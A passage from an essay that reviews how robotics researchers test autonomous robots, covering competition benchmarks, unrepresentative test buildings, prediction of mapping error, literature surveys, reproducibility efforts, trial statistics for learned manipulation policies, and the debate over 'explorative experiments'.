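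In the task benchmarks, too, the best run decided the winner, although the 2009 paper had warned against reporting only the best results. A robot that completes a task in 30% of independent attempts has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of completing it at least once in five. Amigoni and colleagues reply that choosing the best run makes sense for a competition ranking, while a statistical analysis could use all the runs. The distinction is fair, but they acknowledge that the 2014 data were too few for such an analysis. They hoped to collect enough at the final, planned for Lisbon at the end of 2015.

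The competition produced data for other researchers to use. The organisers asked teams to record what their robots sensed and computed, and used a motion capture system to track the robots' actual positions. Of the 76 runs, 52 yielded complete data, and the share rose from 10 of 23 on the first day to 20 of 22 on the last.

In his slides, Amigoni places RoCKIn close to a comparison experiment, which is meant to find the best solution to a given problem. He places none of the competitions he discusses at the level of a controlled experiment. In 2021 Luperto, Castelli and Amigoni were more critical of competitions in general, writing that most take place in relatively small laboratories that are little like real applications. Teams also use different hardware, software and settings, which makes it extremely difficult to tell how much of a robot's performance is due to its mapping algorithm.

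### Unrepresentative buildings

Amigoni, Luperto and Schiaffonati (2017) argue in *Toward generalization of experimental results for autonomous robots* that a robot's performance in one setting gives little information about its performance elsewhere, mainly because researchers choose unrepresentative settings. Whether a setting is representative depends on the application. A tidy office is a reasonable place to test an office-cleaning robot but not a rescue robot.

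In *Towards more realistic indoor environments for the Virtual Robot Competition*, Amigoni, Luperto and Quattrini Li (2014) studied a competition in which simulated robots search a building for victims. Its simulator, USARSim, had a good record of physical realism, meaning that its virtual sensors and motors behaved like real ones. To find out whether it also had structural realism, meaning that its buildings resembled real ones, Amigoni and his colleagues checked a 60-room map from the 2013 final against floor plans of real offices. About 98% of office rooms in the real floor plans opened directly onto a corridor, compared with 27% in the competition map. Many offices in the competition map led only into one another, and its corridors were often dead ends. A robot could do well there by ignoring corridors, which would be a poor strategy in almost any real office.

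The map came from a program that filled a grid with rooms at random. The paper proposed generating maps from patterns of connected rooms that recur in real office plans, and letting a user reject or partly regenerate implausible results. The comparison included only one competition map, and the real plans came from architecture books, which may favour unusual buildings. Still, the gap between 98% and 27% is too wide for either weakness to explain.

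Later work on exploration shows how hard it is to get a varied sample. *MapEx* (2024) describes a robot program that predicts the unseen parts of a building from the parts it has already mapped. Its developers used 149 floor plans from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology campus in Stockholm, and did not use plans from the same building for both training and testing. This tests whether the program works in new buildings on the same campus, but not whether it would work in a hospital. *MapExRL* (2025) uses five test maps from the same collection. *P2 Explore* (2024), which also relies on the KTH plans, acknowledges that performance elsewhere remains "in doubt". Its developers therefore tried their method on a map of a real laboratory, where its path was 231 m long, compared with 246 m and 266 m for two rival methods. However, they simulated the exploration because the robot's computer was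 too weak to run the program, and one laboratory is little evidence of how the method would perform in other buildings.

### Predicting performance before deployment

Amigoni's group then tried to measure how performance depends on the building, and began by automating the trials. In *Improving Repeatability of Experiments by Automatic Evaluation of SLAM Algorithms*, Amigoni, Castelli and Luperto (2018) presented a system that generates large numbers of simulated runs and scores mapping algorithms on them without supervision. Other groups have also automated evaluation. *Benchmarking SLAM Algorithms in the Cloud* (2024) offers software that runs mapping programs under many combinations of sensor settings and parameters.

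In their 2021 study, Luperto, Castelli and Amigoni applied the automated system to floor plans of 100 buildings, including schools, offices and university buildings. The system started with ten runs in each building and used the spread of the results to estimate how many it needed for a chosen margin of error. It then did the additional runs and repeated the calculation until it had enough, averaging 36 runs per building. To score a run, it picked pairs of moments at random and compared the robot's real movement between them with the mapping algorithm's estimate.

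The system discarded and replaced any run in which the robot got stuck or the software failed. The averages therefore cover only successful explorations and do not measure how often the robot would fail to finish. All runs in a building also began at the same point.

To predict the error in a new building, the researchers start from its floor plan and draw the lines that stay as far as possible from the walls. A virtual robot follows these lines until its simulated laser has covered them all, and the program adds up the distance travelled. This takes less than four minutes, while a single simulated exploration of the largest building takes about 44. A straight-line formula then converts the distance into an expected error. Distance alone accounted for 83% of the variation in average position error between buildings for GMapping, a widely used mapping program, and 76% for a second program,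 KartoSLAM. More complicated formulas were only slightly better, and measures of a building's complexity were less closely related to the error. The main reason seems to be that a robot accumulates more error the further it drives.

For two buildings outside the training set, the formula for GMapping predicted position errors of 0.29 m and 0.47 m, while simulation gave 0.35 m and 0.53 m. Both predictions were too low, but the building with the higher predicted error also had the higher simulated error, even though the two buildings have a similar layout.

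Predictions for real robots were less accurate. In the furnished hall, the formula predicted a position error of 0.14 m, but the real error was 0.27 m. That robot's laser covered only 80 degrees, compared with 270 for the virtual robot used to derive the formula. In the authors' laboratory, where the robot was more like the virtual one, the predicted position error was 0.11 m and the measured one 0.09 m, but the predicted error in direction was less than a third of the real one. Both sites are also about the size of the smallest training buildings, or smaller. The study therefore offers no evidence from real robots about large buildings, where the formula predicts the largest errors and a warning would be most useful.

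In a position paper with the same title, Luperto, Castelli and colleagues (2021) imagine a rescue team that has to search a building after a gas leak. The team can send slow robots with long-range lasers or fast ones with short-range lasers, and at present it has to choose from experience alone. Predicting each type's mapping error would help, provided that somebody has already trained a formula for each type and that a floor plan exists. However, floor plans leave out furniture, and the formula doesn't predict the time needed to find victims. Ali, Wan and Zhang (2023), in *Prediction of SLAM ATE Using an Ensemble Learning Regression Model*, instead predict the error from raw sensor data, with an average accuracy of up to 94.7%. Their method needs no floor plan, but a robot must already have recorded sensor data in the building.

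Two later projects extend this work. *Methodologies for benchmarking of robot tasks and systems* (2023), a doctoral thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, models the performance of individual components, such as localization and navigation, and combines the models to predict the whole robot's performance. In *Estimating map completeness in robot exploration*, Luperto, Ferrara and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to assess from a partial map how much of a building the robot has explored and whether it is worth continuing. Using the network's output to decide when to stop saved more than 35% of the time needed to cover the whole area. The researchers trained the network on partial maps of buildings whose full maps they already had, so its output is probably less reliable in a building unlike those.

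## How far roboticists followed the advice, and how the authors revised it

These prediction tools come largely from Amigoni's own group, so they are poor evidence of how roboticists in general run experiments. In a 2014 chapter, Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio had looked for better evidence by surveying 95 robotics papers from a single conference series. They knew of no earlier systematic survey on the subject.

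### Ninety-five papers from AAMAS

AAMAS is a conference on autonomous agents, a field that overlaps with robotics. Its organisers usually put the robotics papers into separate sessions, so the three authors could examine every paper from those sessions between 2002 and 2012. They first recorded whether a paper reported an experiment, which they defined loosely as building a system and running it. They then noted whether the robots were simulated or real, whether the equipment was standard or custom-made, how many settings the tests covered, and what the paper measured. They also looked for comparisons with other systems, statistical analysis, and links to code or data.

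They coded the papers generously. A paper that presented several systems counted as making a comparison even if it compared only one of them with a rival system, and reporting a standard deviation counted as statistical analysis.

Of the 95 papers, 81 reported experiments, including every paper from 2010 to 2012. Simulations were more common than experiments on real robots, and researchers often followed a long series of simulated runs with a simpler demonstration on a real machine. Over the years, more researchers used standard simulators and commercially available robots, such as Sony's robot dog Aibo, and more tested in several settings. Many still did not compare their system with any other, but those who did increasingly chose other researchers' systems rather than variants of their own.

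Amigoni and his co-authors considered the spread of standard equipment the most promising trend, because it lets another team obtain the same robot or simulator and check a result. But a shared simulator also passes its faults on to every team that uses it. They found USARSim in use, for example, the simulator used for the competition map in which so few offices opened onto a corridor.

The papers' statistics were weak even by the survey's lenient standard. In one paper, a robot drove from random starting points to a target in two settings, but only the average distance and speed were given, so a reader cannot judge whether its performance really differed between the settings. Sixteen papers linked to additional material, such as videos or further experiments. When the authors tried the links in April 2012, those in five papers seemed to be broken, including two papers from 2012. Only five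 of the 81 papers with experiments reported cases where the system failed or did badly.

AAMAS alone cannot represent robotics, because researchers who also work on software agents may well simulate more than other roboticists do. The authors wanted to compare it with ICRA, one of the largest robotics conferences, but had no rule for picking out the papers on autonomous robots from ICRA's proceedings. The yearly trends are also unreliable. Two of the eleven conferences had no robotics session and the rest had about ten papers each, so one paper can shift a yearly percentage by about ten points. The totals, such as five papers with negative results out of 81, are more reliable.

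The survey also cannot show that the programme changed roboticists' habits. The 2009 paper appeared only near the end of the period surveyed, and the authors suggest other causes for the improvements. Standard robots save time, and reviewers may have begun to reject papers without experiments.

### Responses from other roboticists

In *Adaptive Experimental Design for Path-following Performance Assessment of Unmanned Vehicles* (2016), Saggini, Riccomagno and colleagues cite both the 2007 checklist and the 2009 paper. They wanted to measure how closely an unmanned boat keeps to a set path. Because experimenters cannot hold wind, waves and currents fixed at sea, they require replicability only for the settings an experimenter controls, not necessarily for the outcome. This is a weaker standard than the 2009 definition. To make up for some of the lost control, they run the boat along each path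 once in each direction and average the two scores, since a current that helps the boat one way hinders it the other.

Because trials at sea are expensive, they used a simulator to choose which paths to test. They simulated ten paths of different shapes, then eight more close to the one the boat had followed worst. From these 18 runs, they estimated the boat's largest average deviation to within 0.05 m of a reference value based on 199 points, on a scale that went up to 6.7 m. Their estimate of the largest Hausdorff distance, a measure the 2007 checklist also recommends, was off by 2.1 m on a scale up to 11.5 m. That error fell to about 0.25 m when they placed the second batch around two poorly followed paths instead of one. They had not yet tried this two-stage plan at sea.

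Other work followed the workshop organisers rather than Amigoni and Schiaffonati. Bonsignorio and del Pobil (2015), in *Toward Replicable and Measurable Robotics Research*, introduced a special issue of the *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. In an article on Robohub, Bonsignorio described the issue as the first on reproducible robotics research and wrote that "there are no more excuses" for proof by video. The Robohub article mentions neither Amigoni nor Schiaffonati. Bonsignorio and del Pobil also called for a community-wide agreement on what a robotics paper should contain. *SwarmRob* (2018) presents a tool designed to meet their requirements. The tool packs an experiment's software into containers, self-contained bundles that run the same way on another computer. This makes the software easier to reproduce, but another laboratory still needs the same robots and a similar floor.

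Fifteen years after the 2009 paper, Norton and Flynn (2024) wrote in *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)* that robotics still lacked formal definitions and frameworks for evaluating reproducibility and generalizability, and they proposed their own.

### Testing robots that learn

Researchers who test trained robot programs now ask for many of the things Amigoni and Schiaffonati recommended. Arkhangelskiy, at least, does so independently, since the paper cites nothing by either of them and relies on Kress-Gazit and colleagues, among others.

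Arkhangelskiy compared four programs that move objects from one bin to another. A computer chose at random which program ran next, and the operator did not know which one was running. These precautions matter because small changes in the set-up can have large effects. When a camera and a bin changed sides, one program's completion rate shifted by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two leading programs. Four reasonable ways of scoring the same data also produced three different winners.

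Good programs are very hard to tell apart by success rate alone. Arkhangelskiy calculates that it takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials to detect a difference of five percentage points. Comparing the full distribution of completion times distinguished two of the three closest pairs with 25 to 30 trials per object, but not the two leading programs. Arkhangelskiy argues that researchers should be able to publish such a failure to find a difference, much as Amigoni and colleagues had asked journals to accept negative results.

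A few teams already meet a high standard. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 trials per task for each program on real robots and 200 in simulation, in random order and without telling the evaluators which program was running. The survey's only criticism is that the team chose these numbers without deriving them. *RaC* (2025) tested each program for hanging up shirts 60 times, with five shirts in twelve arrangements each. It provides 95% confidence intervals and an uncut recording of the whole evaluation. Behnke's objection to proof by video does not apply to such a recording, because viewers can count the failures.

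*HABIT* (2026) reports 20 trials per condition without error bars, on the grounds that this is standard practice and that more trials would take too many physical resources. But a confidence interval can be calculated from the existing trials. For ten successes in 20, the usual formula gives a margin of about 22 percentage points either way. The 20 trials in *HABIT* systematically cover representative arrangements, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but readers would still want an estimate of it.

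Better statistics can reduce the number of real trials needed. In a sequential test, the experimenter checks results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough, under a rule that keeps the risk of a false conclusion fixed. *Physical AI* cites one such test that needs up to 32% fewer trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the method from pass-or-fail results to graded scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that combining real trials with simulated ones reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the two kinds of result agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated.

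Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, reject the idea that fair tests need standard tasks and rooms. A central server assigned evaluators at seven universities two programs at a time, without identifying them. The evaluators chose their own scene and task, ran both programs from closely matched starting positions, scored each program's progress and recorded which one they preferred. The researchers calculated a ranking of seven programs from 612 such comparisons. To check this ranking, they had the evaluators run the other five programs on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from paired comparisons agreed better with these full results than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did.

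This check somewhat favours the new method, because the paired comparisons and the full results come from the same tasks and scenes, whereas the conventional test used its own tasks. Arkhangelskiy also points out that the ranking has no confidence intervals. Still, the project shows that experimenters can give up one of the 2009 principles, reproducibility, and do well on another, repeatability. Nobody could rebuild all the improvised scenes, so the experiment is not reproducible in the programme's sense, but its conclusions draw on many trials at different times and places, as repeatability requires. Atreya and colleagues' method can show which program is better but not easily why, because it is hard to vary one condition at a time, a limitation that they acknowledge and *RoboColosseum* (2026) also notes.

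### Eleven prizewinners and five kinds of experiment

Well before this, Schiaffonati had begun to doubt that methods from physics were enough. Andujar, Schiaffonati and colleagues, in *The Role and Relevance of Experimentation in Informatics*, record a 2012 meeting in Barcelona at which the computer scientist Natalia Juristo argued that no discipline can import its experimental methodology directly from another. Antoine Petit, also a computer scientist, disagreed and saw nothing special about computing in this respect. In her own contribution, Schiaffonati called importing methods from physics only a first step. Physicists want to understand natural objects such as electrons, while engineers test how well things people have made, such as aeroplanes, serve their purpose.

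In the same paper Matti Tedre, then at Stockholm University, distinguished five things that computer scientists mean by "experiment":

| Kind | What the experimenter wants to know |
|---|---|
| Demonstration, or feasibility | Can the system do the task at all? |
| Trial | How well does it meet criteria set in advance? |
| Field | How well does it work where people will use it? |
| Comparison | Does it do better than other solutions to the same problem? |
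| Controlled | Does one factor affect another when outside factors cannot interfere? |

Amigoni and Schiaffonati applied this list to eleven papers that won awards for cognitive robotics at ICRA and another large conference, IROS, between 2010 and 2015. They easily found examples of the other kinds, but hardly anything that fully qualified as a controlled experiment. In one paper, for instance, the researchers ran ten trials to see how quickly a robot learned to help a person move a table, then compared the robot with a version that did not predict the person's movements.

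The authors illustrate each kind with quotations but do not count how often it occurs. Eleven prizewinners from one branch of robotics are not a representative sample, and prize committees may value new ideas more than careful testing. But the result agrees with the AAMAS survey, in which Amigoni and Schiaffonati also see few experiments that come close to controlled ones.

Schiaffonati and Amigoni noticed that researchers often ran tests to find good parameter values, to confirm a hunch, to understand what the robot was doing, or to see how it responded to something new. The team with the table tested what happened when the person paused halfway. Another team, whose robot handled food, tried it on tofu, which it had not been trained on.

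### Why full control may be out of reach

Amigoni and Schiaffonati explain the lack of controlled experiments with an argument by the philosopher Peter Kroes. Traditional control assumes that experimenters are outside the system they study and can set its conditions at will. Kroes argues that both assumptions fail for systems made up of machines, people and institutions. Robotics has a similar problem, because the people who test a robot have usually built it, and the robot works among people and objects that its designers cannot model in advance.

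They also draw on Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between epistemic experiments, which provide knowledge about how the natural world works, and directly action-guiding ones. An experiment is directly action-guiding if it tests whether something people might actually do would bring about an outcome they want. Hansson's example is a clinical trial of a painkiller. A test of a robot meant to help an elderly person at home also qualifies.

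Explorative experiments, in their definition, are directly action-guiding experiments with four further features:

1. They test artifacts, which people have made to fulfil a function.
2. They serve to improve an intervention step by step and find its limits, not to test a general theory.
3. They do not sharply separate designers from experimenters.
4. The experimenter cannot fully control the relevant factors from the start, and establishes part of that control after putting the artifact into its environment.

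The definition is not entirely consistent. The authors suggest that an experiment of any of Tedre's five kinds could be explorative, but the fourth feature seems to rule out fully controlled experiments.

Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, presents the idea as a response to "severe uncertainty", a lack of knowledge that is hard to express even in probabilities. Her example is again the rescue team that must choose between two types of robot after a gas leak. Even a round obstacle can make a robot's behaviour hard to predict if the designers did not allow for it, because the robot may misjudge how to avoid it, steer badly or fail to carry out its plan. Machine learning makes prediction harder, since designers no longer set the details of the model themselves. She therefore proposes introducing robots gradually, first in small buildings without victims and later in larger ones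 with victims, and applies Ibo van de Poel's ethical conditions for experimental technology to this process.

### Exploration as a method and as an excuse

The account is convincing as a description of how engineers develop robots, and exploration is a legitimate part of research. Johnson also recommended exploratory runs, but as preparation for a separate main experiment. Explorative experiments, as Amigoni and Schiaffonati define them, do not require a main experiment to follow.

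Some of their reasons for thinking full control impossible are stronger than others. Designers test their own robots out of habit, and teams can change this by having somebody else run the trials without knowing which program is which, as Atreya and colleagues did. The difficulty of modelling the surroundings is more serious, but it does not rule out control altogether. Doctors cannot model every patient in a painkiller trial either, so they assign treatments at random, and unknown differences between patients tend to balance out. The painkiller trial is Hansson's own example, and it shows that an experiment can guide action directly and still be controlled. Experiments without a theory can be controlled too. Amigoni and Schiaffonati cite the historian Friedrich Steinle, who found that early researchers in electromagnetism often explored very systematically without a theory.

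However, random assignment cannot show how a robot will behave in conditions the trial did not include. Schiaffonati's argument is strongest here, because a rescue team has no representative sample of future disasters to test on.

The idea of explorative experiments becomes an excuse when researchers present exploratory results as evidence of how well a robot works. As an example of exploration, Amigoni and Schiaffonati quote a team that tuned its program by hand until it behaved reasonably. Johnson objected to this practice when authors leave the tuning out of their report. Amigoni and Schiaffonati also observe that most of the eleven papers barely mention the cycle of testing and redesign, and describe in detail only the final, successful tests. In their conclusion they admit that limited repeatability and reproducibility could lead to over-optimistic interpretations, and leave the problem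 to later work. Schiaffonati does not return to it in her 2022 paper, where she contrasts explorative experiments with mere trial and error but gives no test for telling them apart.

Control after deployment would have to supply that test. A team would need to log every deployment, including the failures, and every change it made to the robot between deployments. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the robot had improved or had merely been sent into easier buildings. The team would also have to write down beforehand what it expected to happen. Each building can serve as a test of generality only once, because if the designers adjust the robot after seeing it fail there, the building becomes part of the development. Somebody other than the designers should judge the outcome, for instance by comparing the victims the robots reported with those the human rescuers eventually found.

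Even with careful records, evidence would build up slowly. If a robot succeeded in its first five rescues, all independent and equally difficult, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.
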